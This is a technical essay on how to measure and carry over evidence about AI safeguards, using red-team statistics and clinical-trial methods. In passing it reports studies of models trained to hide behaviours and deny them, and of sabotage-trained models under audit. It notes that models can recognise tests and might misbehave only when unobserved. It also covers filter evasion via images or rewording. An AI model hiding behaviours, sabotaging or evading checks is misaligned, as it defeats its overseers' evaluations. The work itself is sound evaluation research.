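n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

The table gives the results when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one.

| Change in the odds that the system is unsafe | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
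| Fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How far the odds should fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, it should allow release only when the odds of the system being unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, this requires the evidence in the bottom row of the table. That evidence would take fewer than 1,000 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, but more than 90,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

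Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can change the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. She does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare. If one is, she thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

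One harmful reply in 520 is evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%, because a 1% rate would normally produce about five. The single failure still shows that the system can produce the harm, and if that harm is grave enough, the rate hardly matters.

Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one is harder than ruling out a high harm rate. Detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each version. With 520 prompts each, the developer would miss the difference more than three-quarters of the time. A result of "no significant difference" on a benchmark of that size is therefore weak evidence that an update has not weakened the protection.

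### Failing to break a system

Red teams usually change their approach as they go instead of sending a fixed list of prompts, and a good team may break an unsafe system nearly every time. Kaur therefore replaces the two harm rates with q₁, the chance that the whole procedure finds harm in an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If a campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

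Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, because the campaign fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones. If unsafe systems gave harmful replies 0.1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.05%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 replies, all harmless, to lower the odds by as much.

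Another campaign also breaks 90% of unsafe systems but breaks 85% of acceptable ones. It therefore fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 15% of acceptable ones, so a failure reduces the odds that a system is unsafe only to two-thirds of their previous value. Five independent failures would reduce the odds to 0.13 of their original value, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If the campaign broke both kinds of system equally often, its failure would be no evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in all of these cases, so a red team that reports only this figure has not shown how strongly a failure indicates that a system is acceptable.

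These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real red teams. The second rate is especially hard to measure because doing so requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. A developer who knows only an upper limit for q₀ can use that limit to get a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

### Why a campaign is one trial

These formulas count only independent repetitions as trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has run one trial, because the prompts all depend on the same person's ideas and on how the first few attempts went. Counting them as 100 trials, each with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, would cut the odds to (1/9)¹⁰⁰, which is effectively certainty, on the basis of what might be a single afternoon of testing.

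Engineers make this mistake too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes a simulated network that carries a million packets of data in a single run, which gives the researcher a million observations of one experimental result.

To repeat a campaign independently, the developer has to start again with a different operator or random seed and pass on nothing from the first attempt. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations in which changing the written instructions changed both the attacks that an automated red team produced and the harms it found. Different teams with the same instructions may therefore still miss the same harms, so a developer who wants five independent trials should probably vary the instructions as well.

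### Prompts that come in families

Prompts in a fixed benchmark are not fully independent either. Test writers often make many of them from one template, and a safeguard that handles one version will tend to handle the rest. The usual correction depends on the average family size m and the correlation ρ between results in the same family. A correlation of 0 means that prompts in a family are no more alike than any others, and 1 means that they all succeed or fail together. The effective number of prompts is

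n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the second company's 520 prompts would give about the same precision as 153 independent prompts.

Kaur warns against putting 153 straight into the formula for a clean result, because the correction is only an approximation for the variance. Doing so would raise the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. She prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family and gives an upper bound of about 1.2%. Under that model, a system with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass the 520-prompt test 77% of the time instead of 59%.

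The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small model school mathematics problems made from templates and found a correlation of about 0.74. The table shows the results of repeated 100-problem tests as the number of templates fell. The last column shows how often a standard 95% interval, calculated as if the problems were independent, contained the true score.

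| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The intervals stayed about equally wide throughout, so a reader of an ordinary report of the results would have seen no sign of the problem. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, the questions came in families of about 45, with a correlation of about 0.9 within each family, so forty of them were worth roughly one independent question. Coding tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only about 0.03 in Qiu's data.

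None of these benchmarks tests safeguards, but a high correlation is plausible for jailbreaks, since a disguise that gets one request past a filter may well work for others. If the correlation were 0.74, 520 prompts in families of 25 would provide only as much information as about 28 independent ones.

Developers can estimate the correlation from a pilot or from earlier results. When Qiu used pilot estimates to widen the intervals for the mathematics test, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. The correction worked less well for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Red teams often score their attacks in the same way, so the correction may also work less well for them.

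Many published results leave out the information needed for any such correction. Kaur cites the document that Anthropic released with its Claude 2 model in 2023, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so the document does not give the harm rate for individual replies, which are what users receive. Kaur looked at nine such documents, published between 2023 and 2025, and found only one result with both an exact count of harms and an exact total. None of the documents reported how strongly the results were correlated.

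### Systems that the test must catch

A positive control is a system known to be unsafe, which the testers attack in the same way as the product. Attacking it is the only direct way to estimate q₁. If the testers cannot break the control, their failure to break the product is very weak evidence that the product is safe.

A trial with three groups has a similar check. If patients on the existing drug do better than those on placebo, the trial was able to detect a working drug, so a poor result for the new drug is evidence against it. The placebo group corresponds to the unsafe system in a red-team test, because investigators know that each lacks the protection and expect it to do worse. For the hypothetical filter, the positive control was the chatbot with the filter off, which failed 40% of the time.

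That control may be too easy to break. Simple attacks that succeed against a model with no filter might fail against any filter, even one that only looks for a few forbidden words. Breaking the control would then show that the testers can detect a missing filter, without showing that they can detect a weak one.

Drug regulators deal with this when they check whether a medicine disturbs the heart's rhythm. The warning sign is a longer QT interval, which is one part of the heartbeat. Under the FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a study should normally include a positive control that lengthens the interval by about 5 milliseconds, close to the smallest effect that worries regulators. A control that lengthened it by 50 milliseconds would be easier to detect but would not show that the study could catch a borderline case. The equivalent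 for a safeguard test would be a filter that the developer has deliberately weakened until it is only just unacceptable.

How researchers build a control also affects how easy it is to detect. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

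The investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time with that tool on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage mostly disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A developer who used only the first kind of control would greatly overestimate the investigator's ability. A control for one kind of harm is also a poor guide to whether the same test would find another, because success varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

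All 56 models had something to hide, so the study does not show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model that didn't. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also tested harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but someone who flagged three of the five at random would do as well one time in ten. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

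The choice of innocent model can also make a test appear to miss a failure. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) instructed models to show ten odd traits and used an automated tester to compare them with the same models without the instructions. The tester separated the two versions for nine traits. It did not separate them for the tenth, self-promotion, because the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the instructed one.

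A positive control can also overstate a test's ability to detect failures if the product recognises the test and the control does not. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of tests, but identified 45.5% of them as tests when asked afterwards. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* acknowledges that its tests might miss a model inclined to sabotage safety research, because such a model might act only when confident it would not be caught.

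### Where the calculation is fragile

Kaur's sample sizes depend partly on which harm rate counts as acceptable, which the test results cannot determine. Suppose a developer is concerned about a 1% harm rate and wants to cut the odds of that rate, relative to the acceptable one, to a tenth of their starting value. This takes 458 clean replies if the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, but 255 if it is a tenth. The larger figure is more cautious, but neither is right for every product. Her harm rates are also assumptions, since few developers publish reliable ones.

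The formulas hold the scoring rule and the method of attack fixed, so a bound of 0.57% is exact only for one scoring rule and one way of prompting. *ASSERT* (2026) shows that these choices can change the reported rate. In tests of how models respond to people in crisis, the rate differed by more than 30 points between the worst-case way of prompting and a more natural mixture. But in a test of whether models infer sensitive facts about users, none of the changes shown moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points.

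The developer can also benefit from this dependence by using a scoring rule that counts early warning signs as well as completed harms. Such a rule will record more events, so a test of the same size gives more information about them, but the developer then has to argue that the warning signs predict the harm. Kaur leaves open whether attackers that learn as they go could find rare harms with far fewer attempts than her formula requires. She considers this the most important unanswered question about her results.

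### Sampling error and transport error

Sampling error arises because the test included only some of the possible attacks. Transport means applying an effect estimated in one population to another, and transport error is the difference between the safeguard's true effects in the two populations. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between random variation and systematic mismeasurement, and point out that confidence intervals account only for random variation.

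Suppose the hypothetical filter's true effect is 38 points in English chat but a quarter smaller, 28.5 points, for the new agent. Using the old figure for the agent then overstates the effect by 9.5 points, which is the transport error. The table shows the effect of making more attempts in last year's test, assuming the attempts were independent and the estimate was exactly 38 points.

| Attempts with and without the filter | Standard error | 95% interval for the effect | Transport error |
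|---|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 5.1 points | 28.0 to 48.0 | 9.5 points |
| 1,000 each | 1.6 points | 34.8 to 41.2 | 9.5 points |
| 100,000 each | 0.2 points | 37.7 to 38.3 | 9.5 points |

The interval from the smallest test barely includes the agent's true effect of 28.5 points, and only because it is so wide. The larger tests measure the effect in English chat very precisely, but someone who applied their narrower intervals to the agent would be more confident in a wrong estimate of its effect.

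In Qiu's coding data, choosing software projects with equal probability gave small projects too much weight, and scores came out 3 to 4 points too low on average. Adding more tasks chosen the same way would have made the scores more precise without reducing the bias. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of the bias.

For the hypothetical agent, a small test in the new setting would help more than running many more attempts in the old one. A test of 100 attempts with the filter and 100 without it, on requests that resemble the agent's real use, would have a standard error of about 6 points. That is a rough estimate, but the error is smaller than the 9.5 points that would remain after 100,000 more attempts in English chat.

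## Methods for carrying a safeguard result to a new population

The most direct way to find out whether the hypothetical company's filter will protect its new agent is to measure the effect again. The company collects requests like those the agent will receive, in all six languages, and runs each one in a closed test with and without the filter. The safeguard effect measured this way does not depend on last year's campaign.

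Testing the same requests with and without a filter takes fairly little work, because the company can generate each reply once and then check whether the filter would have blocked it. Suppose 300 requests give harm rates of 40% without the filter and 9.2% with it. The effect is 30.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points if the requests are independent. If the company used different requests for the two versions, it would need about 450 for each to get an equally precise estimate.

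*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of this kind on filters that guard the chatbot Claude. The model blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts without the filters and 95% with them, so the filters added 81 percentage points. The 95% alone would overstate the filters' effect because it includes some refusals that the model made by itself.

Testing an unprotected version can also show that a safeguard does nothing. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, two filters that read only text blocked 100 and 81 out of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none of the same requests sent as images. On a model that often answered the image requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no filter, and 59% and 61% with the two text filters. A filter that could read images cut this to 2%. Another model refused most of the requests, so its harm rate was low with or without a filter. A developer who tested only the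 protected version of that model could easily have missed that the text filters did not stop requests sent as images.

The new test should include harmless requests too. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* tested two fixed set-ups for a biology assistant on 104 new pairs of questions, each with one harmless and one dangerous question. Both set-ups still intervened more often on the dangerous questions. But the upper confidence limits on their intervention rates for harmless questions were 52% and 41%, far above the study's maximum of 20%.

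### Finding realistic requests before launch

A company cannot sample user requests for a product that has not launched. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used conversations with an earlier model instead. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

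Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For those involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. The simulation had more difficulty beating a forecast that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model, which is a constancy assumption about harm rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds and was no better overall, but it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, but a developer does not know in advance whether they will.

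Williams and colleagues made their worst error in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That suggests users did not change much between these releases, but the researchers warn against assuming the same when a model gains new ways to act, as the hypothetical company's model does.

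Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. For its internal coding agent, OpenAI had the tools imitated by another model, which had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool results. When a model was then given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

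Real conversations also contain fewer signs of being a test. A detector labelled 5.4% of them as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in every conventional test the researchers tried. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Williams and colleagues measured harm rates without switching any safeguard off, so they did not measure how much a safeguard changes those rates. A developer could measure that effect by replaying the same conversations with and without a filter. Both methods need a sample that resembles future use. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, and old conversations cannot show what attackers will try once they have encountered the new filter.

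The company can check the ordinary part of its sample after launch by comparing it with the requests that arrive. Outsiders usually cannot do this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat predictions were accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, at least in chat.

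### Reweighting the old result

A company that cannot run a new test can adjust the old result for the new mix of users. This relies on conditional constancy, the assumption that the safeguard's effect on people or requests with the same measured characteristics does not differ between the two populations.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2013) illustrate the method in *Likelihood Reweighting Methods to Reduce Potential Bias in Noninferiority Trials* with two trials in infants at high risk from a respiratory virus. The IMPACT trial compared the antibody palivizumab with placebo. The later MOTA trial compared a new antibody, motavizumab, with palivizumab. A much smaller share of infants in MOTA than in IMPACT had a chronic lung disease, and palivizumab had worked less well in infants with that disease.

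| Infants | In hospital with the virus, placebo (IMPACT) | In hospital with the virus, palivizumab (IMPACT) | Share of IMPACT | Share of MOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With lung disease | 12.8% | 7.9% | 51% | 22% |
| Without lung disease | 8.1% | 1.8% | 49% | 78% |

With MOTA's mix of infants, the expected hospitalization rate on placebo is 0.22 × 12.8 + 0.78 × 8.1 = 9.1%. The same calculation gives 3.1% on palivizumab. The odds ratio for hospitalization, placebo versus palivizumab, rises from 2.4 in IMPACT to 3.1. On the logarithmic scale the effect is a third larger (λ = +0.33), so assuming constancy without adjustment would have underestimated the benefit of both palivizumab and motavizumab.

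Likelihood reweighting reaches the same answer by giving each patient in the old trial a weight:

r(x) = share of the new population with characteristics x / share of the old population with characteristics x

An infant with lung disease gets a weight of about 0.22/0.51 = 0.4, and one without it gets about 0.78/0.49 = 1.6. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for a given effect. The method raises each patient's contribution to the likelihood to the power of the patient's weight, r(x), so a patient with a weight of 2 counts as two patients. It then finds the effect that makes the reweighted data most probable. When many characteristics differ, statisticians fit a model that predicts which trial a patient belongs to and turn its predictions into weights. Nie and colleagues advise including only effect modifiers, because other characteristics make the weights more extreme but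 do little to reduce the bias.

Their own data suggest that the trials differed in some way that adjusting for lung disease did not capture. The reweighted results predict that 3.1% of infants on palivizumab in MOTA would go to hospital with the virus, but only 62 of 3,330 (1.9%) did. MOTA's rates were lower than IMPACT's both for infants with lung disease (3.9% in MOTA) and for those without it (1.3%). Palivizumab may still have prevented the same proportion of cases in both trials.

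### The filter in three settings

Suppose the hypothetical company's earlier campaign had covered other settings as well as English chat. The harm rate without the filter was 40% in every setting, but the rate with the filter varied between settings.

| Setting | Harm rate with the filter | Share of the test | Share of deployment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 2% | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
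| Chat in other languages | 8% | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| Agents | 20% | 5% | 30% | 6 |

In the test, the overall rate with the filter was 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.8%. In deployment, it would be 0.40 × 2 + 0.30 × 8 + 0.30 × 20 = 9.2%. The filter works as well as before in each setting, but customers would receive more than twice as many harmful replies per attack. The risk ratio rises from 0.095 to 0.23, which gives a λ of about −0.38 on the logarithmic scale. Measured as a difference, the effect falls only from 36.2 to 30.8 points, which gives a λ of −0.15.

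The new estimate is also less precise. If the company made 1,000 attempts with the filter on, only 50 of them were against agents, and each now counts six times as much. The standard error rises from about 0.6 points to 1.8, and those 50 attempts account for most of it. Another 200 attempts against agents would reduce the standard error to about 1.0.

Weighting is one of three standard ways to make this adjustment, according to He and colleagues. Another is outcome regression, in which the company fits a model that predicts the harm rate from a request's characteristics and then averages the predictions over the new requests. The third, doubly robust estimation, combines the two:

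estimate = average prediction for the new requests + weighted average of the old prediction errors

Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 15% for agents but is right elsewhere. Its average prediction for deployment is then 7.7%. The true rate for agents in the old test was 5 points above the prediction. Agents made up 5% of that test and have a weight of 6, so the correction is 0.05 × 6 × 5 = 1.5 points, which raises the estimate to the correct 9.2%. If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the estimate is still correct because the regression's errors average out to zero. If the company uses the bad regression and also wrongly gives agents a weight of 3, the estimate is about 8.5%.

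*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adapts this method to AI evaluation, using human ratings from one population and automated predictions for both. The method protects against a mistake in one of the two models, but not against a filter that has become weaker within a setting, because all measurements of the filter still come from the old test.

### When the old and new requests do not overlap

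Reweighting works only if the old test included every kind of request that the new population will send. If the test included no agents, no weight could make up for their absence. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) points out that researchers can check this requirement from the weights, but cannot test the assumption that they have measured every difference that matters. In its example, the HIV trial ACTG 175, combination treatment raised the share of patients without a serious event after two years by 13 percentage points. After researchers reweighted the trial to resemble American patients with HIV, the gain was 10 points.

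Checking the weights is easy for a few broad groups, such as languages and products, but misleading for the full text of requests. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tried to adjust the scores of automated judges from one kind of text to another. A program could tell the two kinds apart almost perfectly, so there was no usable overlap. Capping the extreme weights made nearly all the weights equal, so the adjustment changed nothing (the error was 0.362 with and without it). Yet the effective sample size was 23.9 out of a possible 24, which would normally be reassuring. The same method worked well in an artificial test with enough overlap, so the failure came from the data, not a faulty program.

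Matching texts by meaning may help when the tested and new populations overlap weakly. In simulations of this case, *OTROPE* (2026) found that ordinary weighting did badly and that matching on a numerical representation of meaning reduced the error. For a safeguard, this method does not need identical requests in both populations, but it assumes that a filter treats similar requests alike. That assumption is doubtful for attacks, because small changes of wording are a common way to get round filters.

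Even good overlap is not enough to carry a result over if the effect within a group has changed. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on deciding which patients to treat, recommends retraining or a formal transport analysis in that case. If retraining is not possible, it recommends treating only the kinds of patient for whom the trial evidence is strong. Similarly, the company could launch its agent first in the languages it has tested.

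A small new sample can reveal such a change. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a check for automated judges in which the developer collects some trusted labels in the new setting and tests whether the old adjustment is right on average there. If it is not, the developer should redo the adjustment or stop reporting absolute scores. Similarly, a company could compare its predicted 20% for agents with the result of a hundred new attempts. An outside evaluator with access to the agent could do this too, but usually only the company knows the deployment shares used to set the weights.

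### Bounds for untested groups

Suppose 10% of the deployment population belongs to a group that the company never tested, such as speakers of a seventh language. The other 90% have the 9.2% harm rate calculated above and contribute 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.3 percentage points. If the filter blocks every attack in the new group, the group adds nothing. If the filter does not work there at all, the group adds 0.1 × 40 = 4 percentage points. The overall harm rate is therefore between 8.3% and 12.3%.

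This range assumes that the filter cannot raise the harm rate and that the unprotected rate in the seventh language is 40%, but it requires no guess about how well the filter works there. The first assumption is sound for a filter that can only block, but not for every safeguard. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a critic that rewrites answers made some models less safe. If the unprotected rate is also unknown, the upper limit rises to 18.3%. Neither range includes sampling error. Allowing for the 1.8-point standard error of the reweighted estimate would widen the first range to roughly 5% to 15.5%.

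If a range is too wide to be useful, the company has to test the group or add assumptions. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, discuss three options for groups that a study did not include:

- Leave the group out of the claim, which here means describing only the 90% whose settings the company tested.
- Leave the characteristic out of the analysis, which means assuming that the filter works as well in the seventh language as in the others.
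- Keep the group and use outside knowledge to simulate its results.

Zivich and colleagues prefer the third. If experience with similar languages suggests a harm rate of 10% to 25% with the filter on, the overall range narrows to between 9.3% and 10.8%. They accept that the simulation is only as good as that outside knowledge. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) extends the approach to characteristics measured on a scale. For a safeguard, this might be conversation length, if a campaign stopped at 20 messages and some users send 200.

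### Differences that nobody measured

Reweighting can correct only for recorded characteristics. For the remaining differences, He and colleagues cite a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2014. The investigator assumes that an unmeasured characteristic changes the effect, chooses values for how strongly it does so and how much more common it is in the new population, and recalculates the result. Because the right values are unknown, the investigator repeats the calculation over a plausible range.

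In a simplified version for the filter, suppose that no attackers in the old campaign used automated tools, and that attackers who use them succeed more often than others by the same number of percentage points in every setting. The overall success rate then rises by that number multiplied by the tool users' share of the new population.

| Extra success with tools | 10% of attackers use them | 30% use them | 50% use them |
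|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9.7% | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 10 points | 10.2% | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| 20 points | 11.2% | 15.2% | 19.2% |

If the company can accept a harm rate of up to 12%, the table shows when its decision would be wrong. Tools that add 5 points to attackers' success rate would not push harm above that limit even if half of all attackers used them, but tools that add 20 points would do so if only 14% used them. The company can then look for evidence on how much the tools help and how many attackers use them. A red team could measure the extra success in a day or two, but the share of attackers who use tools is harder to learn before launch.

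The company cannot determine from the analysis which cell of the table it is in, and a company that wants a favourable answer can choose a narrow range. Outside reviewers can question the range without private data, so this method is one of the easier ones for them to check.

### Outside data in place of the missing group

The missing placebo group is a severe problem in HIV prevention research, because existing drugs work so well that non-inferiority trials may have to be enormous. Gao, Janes and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Controlled Trial Design for HIV Prevention Trials with a Counterfactual Placebo*, propose adding an estimate of how many people would have caught HIV without an effective drug.

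Two recent trials of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, estimated the infection rate in people without effective protection by testing everyone who came forward to take part. Those who already had HIV could not join, but a further test showed which of them had caught it recently, and the investigators used these recent infections to estimate the rate. Researchers are also studying estimates from the placebo groups of other trials, from groups of people followed before a trial begins, and from biological signs of exposure to HIV.

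Write P, A and E for the infection rates on the estimated placebo, the active control and the experimental drug. Gao and colleagues measure the share of the control's effect that the new drug keeps:

(log P − log E) / (log P − log A)

In the first step of their test, the investigators check that the active control beats the estimated placebo, which directly tests assay sensitivity. If it does, they test whether the new drug keeps a large enough share of the control's effect. The method no longer requires the control's effect to be the same as in an old trial, but it requires a placebo estimate that is right for the new trial's participants.

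Gao and colleagues want to keep a randomised active control even when a placebo estimate is available, partly because it reduces the damage from a bad estimate. Suppose the estimated placebo rate is 1.5 times too high, an error of 0.41 on the logarithmic scale. A direct comparison of the new drug with the placebo estimate contains the whole error. A test of whether the new drug keeps half of the control's effect contains half of it, or 0.20, because the placebo rate has a weight of one half in that comparison. The first step is still exposed to the full error.

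The blocked requests in an AI safeguard's log may be the nearest equivalent to the people screened for a trial. The developer can send each one to the unprotected model in a closed test and see what the model would have answered.

Suppose the new agent's filter blocks 900 requests in a month, and replaying them without the filter produces 700 harmful replies. Reviewers estimate that another 100 harmful replies got past the filter. The unprotected agent would apparently have given 800 harmful replies, so the filter prevented 88% of them. But people try again after a refusal. If the 700 requests came from 200 people who each kept rewording one question, the unprotected agent would have answered each person on the first attempt. It would then have given 300 harmful replies, the 200 blocked and the 100 missed, so the filter prevented 67% of them. The log also omits anyone the filter deterred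 from trying, which would make the true effect larger.

Other substitutes are further from the real deployment. Public datasets such as WildChat contain real users' conversations with older models. Records from before the company installed its filter come from the same company but may cover a different product. In each case, whoever uses the data has to argue that the requests would have been the same without the safeguard. The developer can look for repeated attempts in its own logs, and an outside evaluator could repeat the whole calculation if the developer shared the logs and the unprotected model.

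### Releasing in stages

A developer can also limit the damage from a wrong assumption by releasing the product gradually. One possible first stage is a shadow deployment, in which a new safeguard checks real traffic without affecting what users see. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. The first part of the system sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a closer check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

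A shadow deployment is good at finding false alarms among real users. It reveals much less about attackers, because they see no refusals and so have nothing to work around. The next stage could be to give the new safeguard to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compare them with users who still have the old one. This would be a non-inferiority trial in the real population, and no one would go without a safeguard. But, as in any such trial, the two safeguards could produce similar results because neither works.

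Early users may also differ from later ones. A developer that first releases a product to a few thousand business customers learns little about anonymous attackers, and an attack method may take months to spread. The developer must therefore assume that problems will appear while the release is still small, or that it can react in time if they appear later.

Monitoring helps only with failures that somebody notices. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes having AI models study how users respond in order to find and diagnose new kinds of misbehaviour. This should work for a model that deceives or annoys its users, since many of them will object, but not for one that gives harmful answers to users who want them, since those users have no reason to complain.

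*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), from the security company Sangfor, reports that 15 new kinds of threat got past the company's filter on customers' traffic between April and June 2026. An automated process updated the filter to stop 14 of them. The process failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and handed it to human staff, who had previously dealt with at most three or four threats a month. The count covers only threats that Sangfor detected, but it shows that a filter can change a good deal in three months, so an effect measured in March would be that of a different filter from the one in use in July.

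### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

Monitoring is more useful if the developer has decided in advance how much risk is too much. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes how a hypothetical developer could do this. An "uplift model" converts the time the red team needs to get past the safeguards into an estimate of how much harm the assistant adds.

The main idea is that safeguards delay attackers, and that some attackers give up. Let Q be the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get r requests past them. The model assumes that

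p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of causing large-scale harm after time t, without and with safeguards. An attacker who faces safeguards reaches the same chance of success, only later. The developer combines these curves with estimates of how many people try each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. It then subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist.

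In a hypothetical example, 20 people a year make a serious attempt. Each needs 200 answers and asks for 10 a day. Each has a 5% chance of success after getting all 200 answers, and no chance before then.

| | Days needed | Attempts that last long enough | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Safeguards that add 60 days | 80 | 10% | 0.10 |
| The same safeguards after a jailbreak spreads | 25 | 45% | 0.45 |

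If 0.02 successes a year would happen without any AI, the protected assistant adds 0.08 a year, or 0.43 once a jailbreak is in circulation. The estimate therefore depends on whether the time that real attackers need stays constant.

For this reason, the safety case has the developer keep testing after release. The red team continues looking for weaknesses for months and may search the internet or buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers might. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The paper treats a month as short enough because, in its simulation, a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard takes three months to push the risk over the limit. But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, while the one month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so the plan works only if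 the developer identifies it within two months.

The method also works only for slow kinds of harm. The paper assumes that a novice needs at least two weeks to do serious damage, and leaves faster threats an open problem. It also treats the number of attempts as fixed, which is doubtful in areas such as cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates separately how much AI increases the number of attacks, their chance of success and the value of the targets.

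Outside experts could check some of the inputs by repeating the red-teaming, reviewing the list of harmful requests and testing whether the developer's staff can respond within a month. Estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, and how long they would persist, are expert judgements that are hard to check. The paper describes the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and suggests choosing cautious values, but warns that too much caution would produce false alarms.

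Later work has taken up parts of the approach, but no developer appears to have published a complete case of this kind for a real product. Google's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calls for a safety case alongside the safeguards and lists the chance of circumvention as a factor to consider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers have begun exploring ways to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk. A critic of the industry judged in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had published decent evidence for their safeguards against biological misuse, but not a full and valid safety case.

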